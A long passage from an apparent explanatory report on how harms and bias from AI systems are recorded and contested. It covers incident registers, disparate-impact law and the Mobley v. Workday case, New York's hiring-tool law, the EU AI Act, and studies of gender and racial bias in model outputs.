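Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and its entry in a register. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognize that AI caused it, keep a record and disclose it. The register then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. If half of the harms reaching each filter passed it, about 1.6% would get through all six (0.5⁶).

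Biased decisions often fail to pass the early filters, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software was responsible. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Nobody there can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem. By contrast, a chatbot that insults an American celebrity would probably be in the register within a week.

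By spring 2026, 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the 5,866 submissions received by the AI Incident Database. Most had read an article and passed it on. Agarwal and Nene found that The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times were the biggest sources in 2024. In AIAAIC, 47% of incidents were from the United States and 2% were from India, which has about four times as many people.

Companies' incident counts are also hard to compare. Tesla, Facebook and Google led the AI Incident Database's list of deployers in 2024, but all three are famous and have huge numbers of customers. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to use a company's count as a measure of its safety or guilt.

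Developers could fill some of the gaps, since they see failures that never reach a newspaper. The editors would welcome their reports and rank company disclosures among the best sources. But reporting is voluntary, and none of the 34 reports on Amazon's tool came from Amazon. McGregor points out that liability for faulty products makes companies' records of their own failures politically difficult. A company that publishes a list of its biased outputs helps anyone who wants to sue it.

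### Duplicates and definitions

The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. If the monitor had handled the Amazon story this way, the articles from 2019, 2021 and 2022 could each have become a new incident.

Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but only one case from 2024 and three from 2025 remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

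The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates because people do the grouping, but some of its entries cover one victim and others cover hundreds.

Combining the registers doesn't help much, because they define and describe incidents differently. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025 (*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 2025). Agarwal and Nene found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC shared only six data fields. Of the two, only the AI Incident Database had a field for who was harmed and only AIAAIC had one for the country, so a researcher couldn't use either register's fields to count incidents that harmed women in India.

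### A test against complete records

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision, which provides a rare chance to check a register of AI incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database's monthly count of self-driving incidents from 2019 to early 2025.

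The correlation between the database's monthly incident count and the number of collisions companies reported was 0.12, so the count accounted for only about 1.5% of the monthly variation in collisions. The database listed no incidents in 54% of the months, although companies reported at least one collision in every month. Allowing for late news coverage barely improved the correlation.

Some mismatch is reasonable, since California's rule covers minor collisions that no newspaper would mention. But car crashes should be much easier to track in a register than biased decisions, because a crash leaves a damaged car and often a witness, while someone rejected by a biased system just gets a polite email.

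Reading the entries worked better than counting them. Abraham and colleagues used the articles to work out when Cruise, a robotaxi company, expanded in California and when it stopped, both of which changed the number of driverless cars on the road. They already knew the industry well, which must have helped.

### Turning counts into trends

The press often treats incident counts as a measure of danger. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. According to the OECD, though, incidents have fallen over time as a share of all AI news. Neither figure shows whether a typical use of AI has become more or less harmful.

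In Mengesha and colleagues' 2026 classification framework, the analyst first writes a precise question in the form "Among [these people] that [are exposed in this way], how many [harms] per [period]?" so that the definition doesn't shift halfway through. The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure separately for two periods, using official data if possible, then indirect evidence, then experts' estimates. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no answer, so that a lack of data isn't mistaken for a lack of harm.

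The two trends determine the category:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

For self-driving cars, US crash reports that met the criteria rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, or about 1.9 times. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, or about 3.3 times. The change in crashes per mile is therefore:

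1.9 / 3.3 ≈ 0.58

Self-driving car crashes nearly doubled, but the rate per mile fell by about 42%, which puts the cars in the "mitigating" category. That label can sound too positive, because there were still 484 more crashes than the year before.

As with pooled reports, comparing two periods also cancels any reporting bias that stays constant. But the framework can't supply missing data. The crash figures came from reports that a US regulator requires, and the chatbot estimates relied heavily on numbers OpenAI had published. The registers provided only a minimum. When Mengesha and colleagues tried the framework on deepfake scams and on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms, both came out as unclassifiable.

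Bias in hiring would probably be "unclassifiable" too. An analyst might ask how many qualified women one company's tool wrongly rejects each year. The company would have to disclose how many women the tool screened, and someone would need to estimate the wrongful rejections, perhaps from a matched-pair test or pooled reports. An entry like Amazon's contains neither number. Mengesha and colleagues consider "unclassifiable" a useful result because it shows regulators which data to ask for.

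## The case for complaints with legal force

Supporters of legally enforceable complaints think most reports of bias fail because the company has the evidence and the person complaining can't get it. A court can make a company disclose how many women its hiring tool screened, but the editors of an incident register can't. When a newspaper asked Playground's founder about Rona Wang's headshot, he could reply with a question about dice and say nothing more. A judge could penalize a company for answering that way.

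The law can also make bias expensive for developers. They pay the engineers who look for bias, but the harm falls mostly on other people, so a company that cares only about money may decide not to look. A fine or damages award gives such a company a financial reason to look, if somebody notices the bias and can prove it.

### What disparate impact means

American employment law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that holds one group back more than others, without a good enough business reason. An employer can be liable for disparate impact without intending any harm.

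The idea of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a company that required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both excluded Black workers more often than white workers, and neither had much to do with doing the job well. The Court ruled against the company even though lower courts had found no intentional discrimination. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

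A screening tool can easily break this rule by accident. Suppose it marks down anyone with a career gap of more than a year, and more women than men have taken time off to raise children. If the tool passes 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women, the impact ratio is:

(350 / 1,000) / (500 / 1,000) = 0.70

Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of disparate impact.

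A matched-pair test that changed only the names would find nothing wrong with this tool, because the tool would mark down Greg's gap as much as Emily's. Conversely, a tool that passed 50% of résumés with White names and 48% of identical ones with Black names would have a ratio of 0.96, which looks fine, even though the tool would be treating people differently because of race.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out what each side must prove. The applicant must first show that a particular practice, such as marking down career gaps, causes the difference between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective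 alternative with less impact.

A rejected applicant can rarely complete even the first step alone, because she would need to know how many men and women applied, how many of each the tool passed, and which of its rules caused the difference. The employer or the vendor has those records. She can demand them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence, but usually only after a judge finds her complaint plausible enough to continue.

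### A Dutch student and her exam software

European equality law makes it easier to start a discrimination case. The complainant has to present facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side then has to prove that there wasn't any.

Robin Pocornie, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, used this rule to challenge Proctorio, exam software that watched students through their webcams during the pandemic. She said it kept failing to detect her face and that she had to take exams with a lamp shining on her. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, decided that she had shown enough for it to presume discrimination, and told the university to prove otherwise.

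The university then analyzed the software's records. In October 2023 the Institute accepted that the records didn't show Pocornie had been worse off because of her race. But it ruled that the university had discriminated by handling her original complaint carelessly.

Pocornie lost on the main point, but her complaint led somebody to check the records, which a student couldn't have done alone. However, the proceedings took more than a year, and the Institute's decisions aren't legally binding. The university could have made the proceedings unnecessary by examining the records when she first complained.

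### Mobley v. Workday

In the most important American case, Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

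A hundred rejections aren't strong evidence of bias. Suppose a typical applicant gets past the first screening 3% of the time. About 5% of people who apply for 100 jobs would then be rejected every time by chance (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Workday's software handles applications from millions of people, so this could happen to many of them without any bias. To show bias, Mobley needed evidence of how the software treated other applicants.

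He also had to explain why a software company should be liable for its customers' decisions. Title VII covers employers and employment agencies but doesn't mention software vendors. The court dismissed his first complaint and let him rewrite it, according to Holland & Knight (2025). He then argued that Workday was the employers' agent because they had handed it part of their hiring. Judge Rita Lin allowed that claim to proceed in 2024 because, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, he had plausibly alleged that the tools take part in hiring decisions.

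The ruling matters to anyone who complains about AI. If only employers were liable, each rejected applicant would have to sue a different company over the same software, and none of those companies could retrain it. But Lin decided only that the claim was plausible, and no court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates.

### From one complainant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join his age claim in a collective action, which, unlike a class action, includes only people who choose to join. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the legal standard for this first step is low, and that a judge looks much harder at the case once both sides have exchanged evidence.

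Workday objected that employers use its recommendations in different ways. Judge Lin answered that the central question was whether the system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40, and that common evidence could settle it, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. She also thought a low score might count as a recommendation not to hire, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*.

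Workday also warned that the collective might include "hundreds of millions" of people, more than the number of Americans over 40. Lin rejected this objection. "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice," she wrote, as quoted in the Jewish Council for the Aging's *Hiring Discrimination Lawsuit Claiming Ageism*.

More than 15,000 applicants joined by the March 7, 2026 deadline. A court had in effect collected a large number of individual reports about one system, and its invitation reached people who might never have suspected the software.

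Workday kept trying to end or narrow the case. In January 2026 it argued that the federal age law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere had taken that view, but Lin disagreed. In June she kept the California-law claims in the case, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the age question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

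### What Workday argues now

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and deny the applicants' request for nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

The dispute covers three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday argues that the features were built by two different companies and trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they ...".

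Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. The applicants' statements describe rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. If those figures are right, fewer than a fifth of the employers were using them. A rejection email looks the same whether or not the employer uses AI screening, so including the other employers doesn't mean the applicants were careless.

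Workday's argument is weaker if it uses the similar outcomes to show that the features do no harm, because nearly everyone who applies for a lot of jobs gets rejections and silence. A better test is whether the gap between older and younger applicants is wider where an employer has switched a feature on. Suppose that applicants over 40 are 20% less likely than younger ones to get an interview at employers without the features, and 35% less likely at employers with them. That difference would need explaining. Employers that buy AI screening may differ in other ways, so comparing the same employers before and after they switched it on would be better still.

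Nobody seems to have the age data this would require. Workday says the applicants' expert didn't analyze age because the data Workday handed over doesn't include it. A court can force a company to disclose only records that exist. The expert might be able to estimate ages from graduation dates, or have the software score thousands of invented résumés that differ only in those dates. The second approach would test whether the software treats older people differently, but could miss neutral rules that hurt them.

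The case also shows how slow lawsuits are. By the March hearing, Mobley will have been suing for about four years, and the hearing is about who may sue together, not whether the software is biased. Workday has had plenty of time to change its software, so a verdict may describe a tool that no longer exists. People who joined the case might still get compensation, which none of the other ways of reporting bias offers.

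### New York City's hiring-tool law

A city or country can instead require companies to test their tools and can give a regulator the power to act on complaints. New York City has tried this since July 2023 with Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and tell candidates about the tool.

The audit uses impact ratios, like the one for career gaps, to compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, points out that the audit covers only sex and race. An audit can therefore miss the age discrimination that Mobley alleges. The law also doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

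In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the Comptroller's review of the law's first two years. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32.

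The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in those two years. Misrouted calls can't be the main reason for the low number, because even if three-quarters of all complaints had got lost, the two received would suggest a total of only about eight in a city with millions of workers.

A better explanation is that applicants rarely know there is anything to complain about. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer whose recruiters also read the résumés can decide that its tool isn't covered, and then doesn't have to publish an audit or tell anyone. An applicant who sees no notice can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, isn't covered by it, or doesn't use AI.

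Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 for a violation that lasts a year. That might worry a small firm, but a big employer that expects two complaints in two years has little reason to fear it. The department has promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, and ask some employers to demonstrate their tools. The demonstrations seem the most useful change because they don't depend on an applicant noticing anything.

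Legal penalties can also make companies more secretive. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their bias audits under legal privilege, which generally lets employers withhold the review from regulators and opponents in court. This is sensible advice for an employer, and the review might lead it to fix a biased tool. But applicants the tool had already rejected would probably never learn about the bias.

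### Complaints and incident reports under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to complain and a right to an explanation of certain decisions. It also requires some companies to report their own failures. Much of this doesn't work yet for biased decisions. The EU postponed many of the Act's rules in July 2026, in a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Right or duty | Who acts | When it applies to hiring, credit and exam software |
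|---|---|---|
| Complaint to an authority (Article 85) | Anyone who has grounds to think that a company has broken the Act | Since August 2, 2026, but most rules such software could break start on December 2, 2027 |
| Serious-incident report (Article 73) | The developer | December 2, 2027 |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | The person affected asks the deployer | Probably December 2, 2027 |

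The dates are confusing because of how the EU wrote the postponement. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays the rules that decide which systems are "high-risk" and what their developers and deployers must do. High-risk systems include software that filters job applications, scores people's credit or watches students during exams. The postponement doesn't explicitly cover incident reports or explanations, but both apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules for identifying those systems aren't in force. Latvijas Banka gives December 2, 2027 as the start of incident reporting for such software. The date for explanations is less clear, and a rejected applicant could argue that the right to an explanation already exists.

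Anyone can already complain to a market surveillance authority, a national regulator that can also take unsafe products off the market. But someone rejected by a biased hiring tool today would struggle to name a rule in the Act that the developer had broken, because the requirements for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. Ordinary discrimination law, which Pocornie used, is a better route until then.

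Which authority handles a complaint depends on who built the product and the model underneath it. The European Commission's AI Office handles complaints about a chatbot if the same company developed both, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. It also handles complaints about AI built into the biggest platforms, including LinkedIn, Facebook and YouTube, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A complaint about a hiring tool that runs on another company's model would normally go to a national authority, but most applicants don't know whose model a tool runs on.

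The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* describes the AI Office's online complaint form. Complainants must give their names, say where the incident happened and describe in detail how the company broke the Act. They get a reference number, and the Office tells them if the complaint is outside its remit. The Act requires authorities to take complaints into account but doesn't guarantee an investigation, a finding or compensation.

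The authorities' powers are more impressive. They can demand a high-risk system's training and test data, and sometimes its source code. An authority must evaluate a system if it has good reason to think the system threatens fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act, the authority can give the company at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. Fines for most violations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue.

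A national equality body can also ask the authority to arrange technical tests of a high-risk system when the paperwork doesn't show whether it discriminates. This could be the most valuable power for detecting bias, because one applicant's complaint could lead to a matched-pair test of the actual hiring tool, run by people the developer can't refuse.

Developers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the relevant authority, including breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example. Developers must report as soon as they find a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. They then have to investigate and correct the problem, but they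 can't alter the system in a way that might hide the cause without first telling the authority. The authority must act within seven days and inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights.

This would cover far more biased decisions than a register based on newspaper articles. But the developer has to notice the bias first, and a developer that tests less will find fewer incidents to report. The Act will require developers to monitor their high-risk systems after release, so how well reporting works will depend on whether the authorities check that monitoring.

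California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also require incident reports from developers of the most powerful models. Both laws concern dangers such as mass casualties, stolen models and loss of control over an AI system, and neither covers ordinary gender or racial bias.

People who receive a seriously adverse decision based on a high-risk AI system will be able to ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision. This would have helped many of the people who joined Mobley's case find out whether AI had scored them. But the explanation won't show how the system treated anyone else.

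These rules do little to address representational harm. An app that makes professional headshots or a chatbot that writes children's stories generally isn't classed as high-risk, so Wang would have had no right to an explanation in Europe, and Playground would have had no incident to report.

### Gaps in British law

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that existing laws are "patchy and confused", and that some people harmed by AI won't be able to get redress. Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but no regulator coordinates the others. The committee was especially worried about Black and minority ethnic people, and mentioned the use of AI to profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect these groups.

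The committee also found that people often don't know AI has affected them, and those who do may not be able to learn why a system produced its result. A right to a remedy is of little use to both groups. The committee wants a dedicated AI law, a new regulator, strong penalties and bans on the most dangerous uses. It also wants to hold responsible whoever is best able to prevent the harm, often the developer.

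A single regulator would give people an obvious place to complain, but New York had a department in charge of its hiring law and almost nobody complained to it. A British regulator would also need to inspect systems itself and make sure deployers tell people when AI has helped decide something about them.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

While European countries plan more enforcement, the US government is abandoning disparate impact, the legal idea that best fits biased software. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it wherever possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, then dropped its pending disparate-impact cases and cut funding to state agencies that brought similar ones, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

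On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel went further and declared the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional, including the 1978 guidelines that employers have long used to check their hiring tests. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Transportation and Labor departments have also moved away from disparate-impact enforcement.

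The government's main reason is that the threat of liability pushes employers to discriminate on purpose. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer trying to avoid lawsuits may start adjusting decisions by race until the results look balanced across groups. The Office of Legal Counsel gives the example of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Justice Department says its new position lets businesses "hire based on performance".

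The worry is reasonable, but New Haven lost in the Supreme Court in 2009 because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. So the law already prohibited what the government objects to. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the pressure on employers remains. That is probably true of some employers, but abandoning disparate impact also removes the pressure to drop requirements that have little to do with the job, like those in *Griggs*.

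The Office of Legal Counsel would allow disparate-impact claims only when the evidence strongly suggests intentional discrimination. In practice, an employer would only have to show that a requirement is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. A tool that marks applicants down for career gaps would almost certainly pass. From the start of a lawsuit, applicants would also need to show that the particular practice had caused the difference between groups. That would be very hard for someone rejected by software, because the other side still has all the data at that stage.

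The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability* argues that employers' policies often screen out qualified workers for reasons unrelated to the job, and cites AI résumé reviews as one example. A vendor may not know why its model ranks one résumé above another, so a law that focuses on intent will miss much of the bias in such software.

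The opinion doesn't have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, and private individuals can still sue. Courts may reject its reasoning. For now, its main effect is that a rejected applicant can't expect the EEOC to bring a disparate-impact case and has to find a lawyer willing to sue the employer or the vendor.

The Justice Department's opinion may also discourage employers from checking their own tools. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. In the government's view, even a race-neutral change is discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that found an impact ratio of 0.70 and adjusted its tool to raise the ratio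 could therefore be accused of discriminating against the group that had been doing better.

That argument is much weaker against an employer that fixes a gap found by a matched-pair test. If a tool scores the same résumé lower when the name sounds Black, correcting the tool means treating equally qualified candidates the same, which the government says it wants. Employers worried about the opinion could at least keep running matched-pair tests.

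Some states are instead adding legal protections. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to tell people when they use it, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). The federal opinion doesn't change state or local law, so the California claims against Workday could continue even if the courts adopted the government's reading of Title VII.

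## Disagreement over what counts as a biased output

If a user reports that an image generator drew ten surgeons, all of them men, nobody can say whether that is bias without first deciding what the generator should have drawn. Supporters of all five approaches face this problem, because testers, editors, regulators and judges have to separate unjustified differences from justified ones.

### Three standards for one request

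People mostly use one of three standards:

- Equal treatment: the system gives the same answer whoever asks.
- Accuracy: the outputs match actual proportions.
- Anti-stereotyping: the outputs avoid reinforcing a stereotype, even one with some statistical truth in it.

Take the request "draw a surgeon", and imagine a country where 30% of surgeons are women. Suppose also that avoiding the stereotype means drawing women about half the time. Here is how four generators would do:

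| What the generator draws | Women overall | Equal treatment | Accuracy | Anti-stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only men | 0% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Women 30% of the time | 30% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Women half the time | 50% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Women 60% of the time for female users, never for male users | 30% | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The last row assumes that half the users are women. None of the four generators passes every test, and no other generator could, because accuracy requires 30% women and anti-stereotyping requires about 50%. The conflict would disappear if half of the country's surgeons were women.

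A generator that makes the most accurate guess for each picture can also end up drawing no women at all. If 70% of surgeons are men, a generator that always draws a man will match the gender of a randomly chosen surgeon 70% of the time. One that draws women 30% of the time will match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

Real generators are often close to that. For *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) made 15,000 portraits of hospital staff with six freely available generators. Five drew surgeons as men 92–100% of the time, while the sixth, FLUX.1-dev, drew them as women 77% of the time. In the UK, 17% of surgeons are women, so none of the six matches the British figure, and FLUX is furthest from it. FLUX also drew every nurse as a woman, as the other five did, so it doesn't consistently avoid stereotypes either.

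Researchers disagree about what standard to use when judging whether an output is biased. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) measures images of 30 professions against an even split between men and women. A generator that matched the actual gender split among surgeons in Britain would look badly biased by that measure.

Even a single model can apply two standards to the same answer. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Like people in an earlier study, both models rated the man as more likely to be the doctor. But when asked to judge someone else who had given that answer, the models condemned the person, even more strongly than people had.

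### When equal treatment is the mistake

A matched-pair test normally assumes that the two answers should be the same. Under disparate impact law, however, a rule that treats everyone alike can still be illegal. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that AI researchers rely far too much on equal treatment. They reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring differences between groups.

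Wang and colleagues' tests separate questions of fact from questions of value. One factual question concerns the US military draft, which has applied to men and not to women, so a model that treats them alike on this is wrong. One value question is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans into an occupation where they are underrepresented, and the tests count "yes" as the correct answer. Many people would say no, and Wang and colleagues accept that people with other values may want other tests.

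In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) improved scores on the value questions by prompting models to assess whether group differences mattered before answering. This beat four other prompting methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. They suggest that models have information about the differences but default to equal treatment as a shortcut. That may be right, but higher scores show only that the models' answers agree more closely with the answer key, not that the key is correct.

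### Harsher answers for men

GAMA-Bench is a set of tests that applies the equal-treatment standard to personal advice. Si, Wang and colleagues (*Harsher on Male?*, 2026) used AI models to write 1,298 stories of conflict in which the narrator has behaved badly. In one, the narrator takes money meant for feeding the couple's bees through the winter and spends it on something else. Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, responded to two versions of each story, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

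The table shows the average differences between the answers to men and to women.

| Measure | Close relationships | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Putting all the blame on the narrator | 23 points higher for men | 6 points higher |
| Share of the answer that corrects or accuses | 14 points higher for men | 9 points higher |
| Punitive words per answer | 3.3 more for men | 1.2 more |
| Severity, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.40 higher for men | 0.04 higher |
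| Share of the answer that shows empathy for the narrator | 9 points lower for men | 4 points lower |

In close relationships, the blame gap ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi-2.5 to 37.4 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. Gemini 3 Pro scored the answers, a possible weakness, but GPT-5.4's scores showed gaps in the same direction 97.5% of the time. Three people compared 200 pairs of answers without knowing the narrator's gender, and their majority view matched the automatic scoring in 76–83% of cases, depending on the measure.

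Men's violence toward their partners tends to do more damage than women's, so someone might defend the gap as accurate. That difference could justify an extra warning about violence, but it doesn't explain the blame gap very well, because the gap was 21 points in conflicts over money and 19 points in conflicts involving minor violence. By an anti-stereotyping standard, the gentler answers to women are also a problem if they treat women as less responsible for their actions.

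It is harder to tell whether this is harshness to men or protection of women, because every couple in the relationship stories was a man and a woman, so switching the narrator's gender switched the partner's too. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*. They took 11,270 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, rewrote each with all four combinations of gender, and asked four models for a verdict.

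Making the narrator a woman lowered the narrator's odds of being blamed by 9–52%, depending on the model. Making the other person a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. In one dispute, a man refused to move near his partner's university because the degree didn't seem worth the rent and debt. Three of the models excused him when the partner was his boyfriend but blamed him when the partner was his girlfriend.

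Those odds make the effect sound larger than it was. Switching the gender changed only 5–19% of verdicts, and some of those changes went against women. The net shift in women's favor was about 2 to 5 verdicts per 100 comparisons.

Protection of women probably accounts for most of the 23-point gap, but not all of it. Men still got more blame in GAMA-Bench's public conflicts, where the other person had no stated gender. The two studies used different models and different kinds of story, so nobody can yet say how much of the gap each cause accounts for.

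The gap also varies a lot between tests. Popular AI (2026), a newsletter, cites a November study in which men were assigned an average of only 0.16 points more fault than women on a scale of 0 to 7. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models whether it was acceptable to abuse someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On a seven-point scale, GPT-5.5's average agreement was 6.10 if the victim was a man and 1.04 if a woman. Three other models gave the same answer every time, whoever the victim was.

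### Who sees harm in an output

People also disagree about whether the same output is harmful, partly because of their own identities. In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) showed each of 2,179 Americans four pages of image-search results. Earlier researchers had called three of the pages biased, and the fourth showed flowers or trees. Participants rated the harm on a seven-point scale.

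The table shows how many people called each kind of page at least somewhat harmful. In each cell, the first figure is for people in a marginalized group and the second is for everyone else.

| Search | By gender | By sexual orientation | By race |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Professor style" or "doctor" (only men) | 69% / 45% | 67% / 57% | 55% / 62% |
| "Weddings" or "romantic couples" (only heterosexual couples) | 42% / 24% | 47% / 28% | 28% / 35% |
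| "Babies" or "CEO" (only white people) | 75% / 56% | 76% / 62% | 63% / 66% |

After accounting for other factors, people of marginalized genders had 1.6 to 1.9 times the odds of giving a more severe rating. People who often experienced discrimination also gave more severe ratings, as did people with friends or relatives of a marginalized gender or sexual orientation. Familiarity with algorithms made no clear difference.

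People of marginalized races were no more likely than White people to see harm. I give this result little weight because the study put all of those races into one group, and only the "babies" page was purely about race. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate pictures, including violent, sexual and stereotypical ones. A Black rater gave a higher harm score than a White rater 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A woman gave a higher score than a man 55% of the time.

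Kingsley and colleagues also read a sample of the participants' reasons. Some people who saw no harm said the pages simply reflected society, which is the accuracy standard. One person who did see harm also appealed to accuracy, pointing out that there are "lots of black and female CEO's not pictured". Looking up the figures could settle part of this disagreement.

### How a majority vote hides a harm

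A company that receives thousands of reports may ask a panel of raters whether each output is harmful and go with the majority. Suppose that 10% of raters belong to the group an output depicts. If 80% of them see a harm and only 20% of the other raters do, the share who see it is:

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%

A panel of five random raters would reject the report about 89% of the time, and more than half of such panels (0.9⁵ ≈ 59%) wouldn't include anyone from the group. A larger panel would be even more likely to reject it. On a panel of a hundred, the share of raters who saw the harm would almost certainly be near 26%, too few for a majority. Even if everyone in the group saw the harm, 44% of the other raters would have to agree for the report to win a majority.

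This could easily have happened with *WeAudit*, where most of the checkers sometimes missed a harm that the whole research team could see. The remedy is to recruit enough raters from each group and analyze each group's answers separately. Rastogi and colleagues recruited 23 to 25 people from each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, which is enough to detect a split as wide as 80% to 20%.

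A high harm rating from one group is a good reason to read its members' explanations, but not a reason to let that group veto the output, because the explanations may turn out to be weak. Conservatives who feel that a chatbot demeans white men are entitled to the same hearing as anyone else.

### Google's correction for one bias

In February 2024, Google launched a feature in its Gemini app for generating pictures of people. Google had tuned it to show a range of people so that, for example, a request for football players wouldn't produce only one ethnicity. But it also showed a range when that made no sense. Vitali and Banaji mention its racially diverse pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers and American founding fathers.

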